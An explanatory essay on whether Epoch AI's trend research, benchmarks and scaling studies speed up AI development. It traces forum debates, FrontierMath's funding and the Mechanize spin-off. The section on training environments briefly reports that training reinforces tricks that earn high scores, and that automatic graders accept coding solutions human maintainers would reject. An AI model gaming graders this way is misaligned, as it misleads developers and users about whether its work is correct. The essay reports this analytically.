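# Does Epoch AI's research on AI trends speed up AI development?

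## What Epoch AI publishes, and the first objection to it in 2022

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that collects data on how developers build AI systems and forecasts where the trends lead. Its best-known figures are for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since the week Epoch launched in June 2022, people worried about the dangers of AI have asked whether such figures cause acceleration, meaning that more capable AI arrives earlier than it otherwise would.

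Epoch AI grew out of a volunteer project. According to its *Making sense of AI*, the group began in 2021 by compiling information on hundreds of machine learning models, and founded an organisation after the success of a 2022 paper on training compute. In *Announcing Epoch*, Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) named a founding team of seven: Jaime Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They wanted to clarify when and how developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They thought grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers needed the answers to decide on strategy, and did not list investors or AI companies. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with an AI governance team, acted as fiscal sponsor, and the founders worked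 closely with Open Philanthropy, a funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Anyone can download Epoch AI's data and research for free, including people the founders did not have in mind. Its main database now lists more than 3,200 AI systems, going back to 1950. Epoch also publishes datasets on chip sales, data centres, company finances and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing what models can do). It has studied algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given level of performance requires) and the bottlenecks that might stop growth.

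That is why critics call the work dual-use, meaning that it can protect people but may also add to the danger. A published virus genome, for example, helps vaccine makers but could also help a bioterrorist. Epoch's work can inform safety research and policy, but the worry is that it could also speed up AI development.

### Estimating training compute

Some developers report how much compute they used. Many do not, and Epoch then has to estimate it, preferably by counting operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a network of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so this forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so as to reduce the model's error.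 As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass involves two calculations at each layer, each about as expensive as the forward pass, which adds another 4 FLOP. The sum gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

When the size of a model or its training data is unknown, Epoch can estimate training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice (typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs). OpenAI reported that training its 2020 model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. At a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30 percent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

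These figures are rough, and Epoch grades them by uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a "confident" figure has a 90 percent interval from a third of the stated value to three times it. For a "speculative" figure, the interval is from 1/31 of the value to 31 times it. Epoch grades its GPT-4 figure as speculative because it had only second-hand reports of how OpenAI trained the model.

### The compute trends paper

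*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) launched the institute. It plotted the training compute of 123 milestone systems on a logarithmic scale against their publication dates and fitted straight lines to the data. A straight line on such a plot means growth by a constant factor each year, and its slope gives the doubling time.

They found that compute grew at about the rate of Moore's law before 2010, and much faster after deep learning took hold. They also found that a separate group of very large models emerged in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Large corporations trained these models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, has a newer figure for the most compute-intensive language models.

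| Models | Number in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 1.5× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Frontier language models, since 2020 | top five over time | 5.2 months | 5× | Epoch AI |

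The large-scale line is the weakest part of the paper. Sixteen models support it, the doubling time could lie anywhere from about 8 to 17 months, and Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which systems belonged to the group before they justified the choice with a statistical test. They said openly that they were not confident in the distinction. Anyone who had bet on that line would have bet too low. Four years of growth at 2.3-fold multiplies compute by about 29, while four years at the fivefold rate of frontier language models multiplies it by 625. (The two samples differ, so this is a comparison of forecasts rather than a correction of one by the other.)

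In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had already published a similar analysis on OpenAI's blog, which used 15 systems and found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months. The paper by Epoch's founders used a larger dataset and found a longer doubling time.

### One calculation, two readers

By the rule of thumb, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If its successors use four times as much compute each year, close to the 2022 rate for regular-scale models, they will reach a threshold of T FLOP in log(T ÷ (6.3 × 10^24)) ÷ log 4 years. That is about four months for 10^25 FLOP and two years for 10^26.

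Regulators can use the growth rate of training compute to estimate when rules will start to apply. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who knows the growth rate can see that this threshold will soon cover successors of quite ordinary models, and can plan staffing or change the threshold. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will pass a given threshold through 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

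An investor deciding whether to finance a data centre or a chipmaker can use the same two years of growth to estimate how much hardware AI developers will want. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of NVIDIA's H100, and runs at 40 percent utilisation, the original model needs some 2,000 chips for 90 days. The 10^26 FLOP successor needs about 32,000 chips for the same period and, by Epoch's formula for power draw, roughly 44 megawatts to run them.

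Epoch cannot give the regulator the date and keep the chip count from the investor, because both follow from one growth rate. The calculation is not equally useful to both, though. An error of a factor of 3 in the starting estimate moves the crossing date by nine and a half months, which is more than twice the length of the four-month forecast but matters less to someone planning years ahead. The trend also doesn't tell the investor whether the compute that developers bought was worth buying. For that, a reader in 2022 had to go to studies of how performance improves with scale, such as the one Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020.

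### The exchange under the launch post

The founders announced Epoch on 27 June 2022 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in risks from AI. Two days later, a commenter who used the name ofer asked how they decided what to analyse and how to present it. ofer wrote that forecasts of transformative AI could be extremely beneficial, but that "getting many people more hyped about scaling up ML models" could be counterproductive. (Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data.) The launch post had linked to coverage in *The Economist*, and ofer pointed out that the magazine had presented the work under the title "The blessings of scale", but expressly did not claim that the article had done net harm.

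Sevilla replied twice the same day. In one reply, he described Epoch's procedure for deciding whether to publish. Any staff member could object when a colleague announced a plan to publish, and the staff would then discuss it. If they agreed that the harm outweighed the benefit, they would hold the piece back. If they could not agree, they would consult trusted partners. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers.

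In the other reply, Sevilla said he wished more people in AI would think about the harm a publication can do, but argued that in AI safety "the pendulum has swung too far" towards secrecy. He thought talk of scaling was unlikely to push major companies to invest much more, since there were "already huge incentives", and that people working on safety would benefit from seeing the best available estimates.

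Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often the procedure had changed anything. Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular products, none of which had led to a substantive change. He said that Epoch had also dropped a project or edited information out of an article at least three times, thinking it might be better not to draw attention to a topic.

This answer concedes more than the argument about incentives does, because there would be little reason to withhold anything if publication could not affect what AI developers do. Epoch and its critic agreed that some findings are better not advertised, but disagreed about which ones. Outsiders could not judge how well Epoch chose, because they could not know what it had left out. Sevilla was uneasy about the question itself, because an organisation with secret projects might have to lie when somebody asks about them.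 Sevilla had downvoted the thread partly for that reason, but then withdrew the downvotes and admitted to overthinking it.

### How far the reply about incentives reaches

The reply is hard to fault when applied to major companies. They knew their own training compute without Epoch's help, and the large-scale group in the 2022 paper consists of models they had already built. A company looking for encouragement would have found more in OpenAI's steeper trend from 2018. Epoch's chart probably had almost no effect on what these companies did.

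Smaller firms had no such records, but they could learn from a free database how large the leaders' training runs were and what hardware those runs used. That might help a start-up choose the right size of model, or it might discourage founders whose budgets couldn't keep up with fourfold yearly growth.

The reply that companies already want to scale does not answer the objection as it applies to investors. Companies need money as well as a motive to build bigger models, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. Outsiders supply much of that money, and they see less of the evidence than the companies do. If a clear chart from a disinterested source leads them to invest sooner, it can speed up a company whose own motives have not changed. Nobody in the thread offered evidence that this had happened.

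Governments could go either way. The same curve supports a compute threshold in one ministry and a subsidy for chip factories in the next.

The reply is stronger now than it was in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. One more chart adds little to the motives behind spending on that scale. But spending in 2026 doesn't show what was true in 2022, and the size of the later increase suggests that people with money were still open to persuasion. Most likely, the technology itself changed their minds. Epoch AI estimates that additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

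### Information in models of an AI race

Theorists had already asked whether information makes a race to build AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety reduces performance, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

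With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas put the risk of disaster at zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own; 33 percent if each team knows only its own; and 42 percent if every team knows them all. Teams that know nothing about capability have even odds of winning and gain too little from cutting corners to risk it. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity and μ are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

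In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added chance to the contest between two states, so that the better performer usually wins but may be unlucky. A race's "decisiveness" is how reliably a small lead brings victory. They again found that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge was safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness was high. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and unless decisiveness is high, this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are nearly even.

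In both models, teams learn how capable they or their rivals are, whereas Epoch published an industry-wide growth rate in 2022, which gives everyone the same information and doesn't show who is ahead. The models also cover only who wins and how safely, not how soon. They therefore cannot show that information speeds up development, only that it makes teams more willing to cut corners.

Two passages are closer to Epoch's case. In a footnote, Armstrong and colleagues treat not knowing how hard AI is to build, or which approach will work, as a form of ignorance about one's own capability, so in their model, research that removed this ignorance would raise the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results on fission.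 By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining time to a bomb. It invested heavily, and spending on safety fell relative to spending on performance.

A chart showing what each additional unit of compute yields might do something similar for AI. The compute trends paper showed only how much compute developers had used, so the analogy fits it poorly. The analogy better fits research on whether scaling can continue and what it would produce.

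Epoch has since moved closer to publishing the kind of knowledge the race models describe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of computing capacity for five leading developers, by name. Newer models, in which firms do choose their speed, give some reason to welcome this. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival responds. However, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Estimates of chip capacity are in any case a poor substitute for the observation assumed in this theory, since a developer can stop advancing its AI models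 and still use all its chips to serve customers.

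## Research on bottlenecks and benchmarks, 2023 to early 2025

Epoch's 2022 paper recorded how much compute developers had already used. Over the next two and a half years, Epoch studied how fast training methods were improving, what might stop training runs from growing, and how far developers could spread one run across more chips. In 2024 it built a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. Developers could use some of this work more directly than a chart of past trends. In early 2025 Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, accepted that parts of it might speed up AI development.

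### How fast training methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly algorithmic efficiency had grown. They gathered about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard samples of text. They then fitted a formula in which a model's error falls with more parameters, more training data and a later publication date, which stands in for better methods. From the fit, they estimated how long better methods took to improve performance as much as doubling compute would.

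The compute needed to reach a given level of performance was estimated to halve every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take half as much in 8.4 months and about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. Regulators can use this estimate because a fixed compute threshold will miss increasingly capable models as efficiency improves.

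The figure is less useful to a developer, because it gives the speed of improvement but not the methods behind it. Ho and colleagues warned that their method could not reliably measure the value of specific innovations. They did estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was worth about seven times as much compute, but its value was already well known by 2024. Another result could be more useful to investors, because it gives them a reason to spend on chips. More compute and data explained 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance, and better algorithms only 5 to 40 percent.

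Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on one scale and found somewhat faster progress than earlier studies had. In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train could be matched two years later with 10^23. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, used Epoch's compute estimates to estimate 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

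It is less clear what these numbers measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presented evidence that two changes account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more at larger scale. If that is right, a small lab cannot count on its costs halving every eight months, because much of the saving appears only in large training runs. But Ho pointed out that the evidence comes from extrapolating experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. Ho also thought better training data probably explains many gains that earlier work had credited to algorithms.

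### Correcting the Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less data or a small one on more. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance, then used the result to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens for each. In one of their three methods, they fitted this formula:

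loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that DeepMind's constants did not fit the data. Those constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20. The stated margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind confirmed the mistake. They had averaged errors instead of summing them, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

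Anyone who had chosen a model size with the faulty constants could save a modest amount of money by switching to the corrected ones. By the corrected formula, a developer with Chinchilla's budget who used 70 tokens per parameter would need about 17 percent more compute to reach the same loss as with the optimal ratio. Few developers can have wasted even that much compute, since DeepMind had used the right ratio for Chinchilla itself, and many developers exceed it on purpose because small models are cheaper to run.

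The correction mattered more to researchers who reuse the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites the correction and finds DeepMind's original advice sound. Developers benefited mainly from that advice. In their study of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues calculated that the advice cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four.

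### Whether scaling could continue to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the 2030 supply for each of four possible bottlenecks and the largest training run each would allow.

| Bottleneck | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | What could raise the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | Linking several sites |
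| Power, linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | New gas or solar plants, in three to five years |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | More chip packaging and fast memory |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Text generated by AI |
| Latency (delays in passing signals) | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Faster networks, larger batches |

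Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power was likely to run short first. It based its estimate of the power needed on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training would together reduce the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or some 6 gigawatts.

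Utilities, chipmakers and investors could all act on the study, which set out which shortage would come first and roughly how long it would take to fix. It also described the reward, models as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch wrote that whether developers went ahead would depend on their willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A government could use the same table to find points where it might slow the growth, but the study was about whether growth could continue.

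Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, have since forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, in a forecast reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Epoch's *AI in 2030* still expects exponential growth to last until then, but its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects slower growth because larger data centres take longer to build. The slowdown had not reached the biggest sites by June 2026, when Epoch's *AI scaling* reported that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

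### Spreading one training run over more chips

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a more technical paper published that November, examined the latency row in the table. It modelled how developers divide a training run among chips and how much data the chips must then exchange. Past about 10^28 FLOP in a three-month run, moving data starts to take so long that chips stand idle. At the growth rate of the time, training runs were about three years from reaching that size.

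There is also a hard limit. A model trains in steps: it processes a batch of tokens, adjusts its parameters and repeats. Larger models need more steps, so in a fixed period each step has to be shorter, until there is no time left for signals to pass between chips. At 20 tokens per parameter and four matrix multiplications per layer, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the limit as:

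parameters ≤ (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

With batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest model that can be trained in three months has 400 trillion parameters and requires about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

This study comes closest to engineering advice of those described here. Epoch AI named larger batches as the most promising way past the limits and showed that one recently published rule for enlarging them would let efficient training continue to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. It also listed the experiments not yet done that would help most. About two weeks later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, released a tool that lets anyone test a training set-up.

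It's harder to say who gained from this. Epoch suspected that the leading labs already had unpublished results on batch size, and developers without such results were far from training runs of 10^28 FLOP. Hardware designers may have had more to learn, since the paper identified the delays they would have to shorten. Epoch later turned to the shortage of power. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, but Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

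### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very hard mathematics problems. It kept the problems unpublished so that models could not train on the answers. Leading models solved less than 2 percent of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 percent, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark had not known about the funding. LessWrong is a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

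Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then stated that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch could test any company's models on them but could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Until that set was ready, Epoch could not independently confirm o3's score.

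Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. That explains why Epoch did not tell the public, but by its own account the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, as long as it did not name OpenAI. In June 2025, Epoch AI admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only those who asked, and called this a mistake. As a result, mathematicians who would not have worked for an AI developer had lost the chance to refuse.

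### Whether a benchmark speeds up progress

OpenAI would have had the same access even if Epoch had told every contributor from the start. Epoch's not doing so is a separate issue from whether the access helped OpenAI build better models.

Three hundred problems add little to a large company's training data. Critics on LessWrong were more worried about developers using the problems to measure models during development. A developer that has both the problems and the answers can score many small experimental models, keep the changes that raise the score, and try again. If it had to send finished models to Epoch for grading, it would learn how good they were but get much less help in improving them.

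Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, which would not rule out using them to compare experiments. OpenAI staff denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders could not check this. The contractor who complained had heard that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which usually means comparing versions of a model during development, but this second-hand report is weak evidence. Besiroglu also argued that OpenAI would not spoil the benchmark by training on it, because labs "benefit greatly from having truly uncontaminated test sets". That argument also supports the critics' premise that a good test is valuable to the company being tested. Epoch may still have added little, since a company with so much money might otherwise have bought or built a similar benchmark.

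In July 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models from human feedback, made a general case for openness in the post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He was writing about tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. He thought that publishing the tests and their results would reduce the risk from powerful AI, because society can respond better to a danger when more people understand what AI can do and how fast it is changing.

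Christiano conceded that such information may attract investment and leave less time to prepare. He thought this downside was tolerable for agents, partly because agents that reason in steps people can read are safer than opaque systems of similar ability. He also argued that if developers neglect easy improvements now, they will make them in a rush once investment increases, so some progress today means slower progress later. He would still have hesitated to speed up agents deliberately, and he did not claim that his argument was complete.

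This supports publishing FrontierMath scores, which showed the public how quickly AI was improving at mathematics. It gives less support to handing one developer the answers, since the public learns nothing from that. It gives the least support to the paper on distributed training, because Christiano thought the danger came mainly from scaling up opaque systems, which bigger training runs do.

### Claybrough's challenge and Sevilla's reply

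In early 2025, Jonathan Claybrough criticised Epoch on LessWrong for telling investors and policymakers that AI was "a huge economic deal" and which bottlenecks to work around, and for building benchmarks for developers to aim at, while seeming to say nothing about risk. He wrote that its latest podcast had discussed AI replacing human workers within five to ten years without hinting at any danger. Claybrough found this puzzling because Epoch was funded by Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for their concern about existential risk, and asked how Epoch expected to make the world better.

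Sevilla gave a personal answer, warning that other managers might disagree. He said he took AI risk seriously and had co-founded Epoch partly to get evidence about it. Over the previous two years he had become more sceptical after seeing how society reacted to AI, taking part in several risk evaluations, and watching the technology develop more gradually than he had once expected. He now worried less about a violent AI takeover than about the concentration of AI development and how ordinary humans would keep their wealth in the very long run. He also wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and would accept some added risk for that. He leaned towards slightly faster development but was nervous about it, because he thought his beliefs were "brittle".

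Sevilla confirmed that Epoch's management had chosen not to discuss risk in public or work publicly on measuring it. His reasons were that staff disagreed about the risk, so Epoch had no common view to present, that talking about it would alienate sceptics, and that the evidence was weaker than Epoch was comfortable writing about. Some people had told him they hoped Epoch would first gain influence and then speak out, but he rejected that plan and said to expect about the same amount of talk about risk as Epoch grew. The podcast was a fair sample of that talk. It had discussed how the share of the economy owned by humans might shrink, with or without an AI takeover.

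Sevilla thought Open Philanthropy funded Epoch mainly to gather evidence for its own models of AI. Two of the funder's senior staff had praised the paper on algorithmic progress for providing such evidence. Open Philanthropy also wanted clear evidence on questions that matter for policy, but Epoch had full editorial control and had turned down topics the funder's staff suggested.

Sevilla's main defence was that reliable evidence improves decisions elsewhere. He wrote that Epoch was therefore willing to publish work, such as FrontierMath and the distributed training paper, that might "plausibly speed up AI development in service of that mission".

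In 2022, Sevilla had answered a similar worry by saying that companies already had huge incentives to scale. Now he granted that some of Epoch's work might speed up AI, but argued that it was worth doing anyway. He did not say how large he thought the effect was, or how much acceleration would be too much. Without such a limit, outsiders cannot easily tell when Epoch would decide against publishing.

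Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of AI models, defended Epoch. He said most of its staff were concerned about risk and fairly open about it, though they tended to expect powerful AI later than many others on the forum did. He argued that Epoch helped by informing people about where AI was going, and could do that without mentioning risk. Listeners to such a specialised podcast mostly knew the arguments about risk already, he said, and repeating them everywhere would be annoying and preachy.

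Another commenter agreed that not every episode had to mention risk but found it strange never to mention it, because listeners would infer that these well-informed people were not very worried and conclude that they needn't worry either. A third replied that plenty of well-informed people do worry in public, and that visible disagreement encourages people to look into the matter themselves. That may be true of the podcast's audience, but it is less likely to be true of a utility or an investment firm that reads the 2030 study for its forecast of power demand and may never come across the opposing view.

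## The founding of Mechanize and the charges against Epoch, April 2025

In early 2025, Sevilla accepted that some of Epoch's work might speed up AI. In mid-April, three researchers from Epoch announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to speed up AI. They were Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director; Ege Erdil, a co-author of the paper on distributed training; and Matthew Barnett. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for about another month. Sevilla, who remained director, later counted four departures in all.

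The blogger thezvi reprinted the launch announcement and many of the reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. The founders promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for "the full automation of the economy", and wanted to achieve this as soon as possible. They measured the market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year. Their investors included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe; the AI researchers Jeff Dean and Sholto Douglas; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Epoch reposted the announcement on X and wished the founders luck, which some critics took as approval.

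### How a training environment improves a model

By 2026 Mechanize was focusing on software engineering. It builds training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) describes environments in which an AI agent adds a feature to a program, deploys an application or looks for bugs in unfamiliar code.

Each environment needs a starting situation, some tools and a grader. The model attempts the task several times, and training then adjusts its parameters so that the steps in better attempts become more likely and the steps in worse ones less likely. In one common method, the weight of each attempt is:

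weight = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

A useful task is therefore hard but not too hard. A model with a 2 percent chance of success will fail all eight attempts 85 percent of the time, while one with a 30 percent chance will do so 6 percent of the time. The grader also has to be reliable, because training reinforces any trick that earns a high score. Reed (2026) noted in *The Goodhart Singularity* that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

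People who build benchmarks already have these skills. Like a training environment, a benchmark consists of tasks and a way to grade them, but its scores go into a report instead of being used to train the model. Mechanize makes both. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, a benchmark that gives an agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console.

It's less clear how much each environment adds to AI progress. Reed reports that, according to Mechanize, one engineer spends a week on an environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model. Reed doubts that such training carries over well to other tasks, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. If Reed is right, each environment mostly speeds up progress on a single skill.

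Google evidently thought the skills were worth buying. Mechanize raised money at a valuation of $500 million in April 2026. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described talks for Google to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) put the price at more than $1.5 billion. By September, Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Erdil works there too.

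### Whether Epoch's research fed capability work

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied to Besiroglu that the announcement seemed like "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". Dyos quoted this reply without naming him. Habryka also wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

Barnett replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the company did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' earlier work. Chris Leong, one of the company's most persistent critics there, objected that "meaningfully" left a lot of room for such use. But nobody in these exchanges pointed to any Epoch material in a Mechanize product. The Mechanize products known since then are for software engineering, not mathematics, the subject of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark.

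Epoch's research may well have helped the founders decide what kind of company to start. Michael Dickens, another critic, said it would be surprising if Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had played no part. According to thezvi's summary of a podcast with Patel that April, Besiroglu and Erdil argued that training compute could grow only about another thousandfold before the growth slowed. Anyone who believes this has a reason to look for progress elsewhere, such as in better training data.

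None of this shows that Epoch's published data sped up AI. The people who left moved from measuring AI to improving it and took their skills with them, but they would have had the same skills, and much the same knowledge, if Epoch had kept every chart private. Their departures also don't show how the many other readers of those charts used them.

### Using knowledge gained among colleagues

Leong's own complaint, posted on LessWrong and the effective altruism forum, was about trust. Forecasting groups need staff with varied opinions to counter bias, and they need outsiders to talk to those staff freely. Leong argued that this works only if people who worry less about AI risk don't use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom". Otherwise outsiders will share less, and funders will have more reason to hesitate. Leong wanted people to discuss a norm for using such knowledge, perhaps somewhat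 like the rules for doctors and lawyers.

An Epoch employee called this attitude "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts from its own advocates. Leong replied that people should listen to good forecasters whatever their views, but that funders and employers could still be choosier about whom they support.

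Another commenter asked what the founders had done wrong. A doctor must not reveal a patient's records, the commenter argued, but that rule covers specific information. Leong seemed to want a much broader rule, under which nobody could use what they had learned from collaborators against those collaborators' interests. The commenter asked whether people who left OpenAI over safety concerns should use their experience only in ways that OpenAI would approve of, and said nobody had shown that the founders had broken a promise or revealed a secret. When the commenter pressed Leong to name the misuse, Leong answered that the founders were "recklessly accelerating AI".

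That answer makes the charge depend on whether faster AI is bad, which the two sides already disagreed about. A norm that defines misuse this way will not bind anyone who thinks faster AI is good.

Whether the founders hid their views matters in judging the charges. Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration. Habryka, by contrast, thought they had "clearly communicated safety priorities online", but the quotation thezvi gives to support this comes from Sevilla, who did not join Mechanize.

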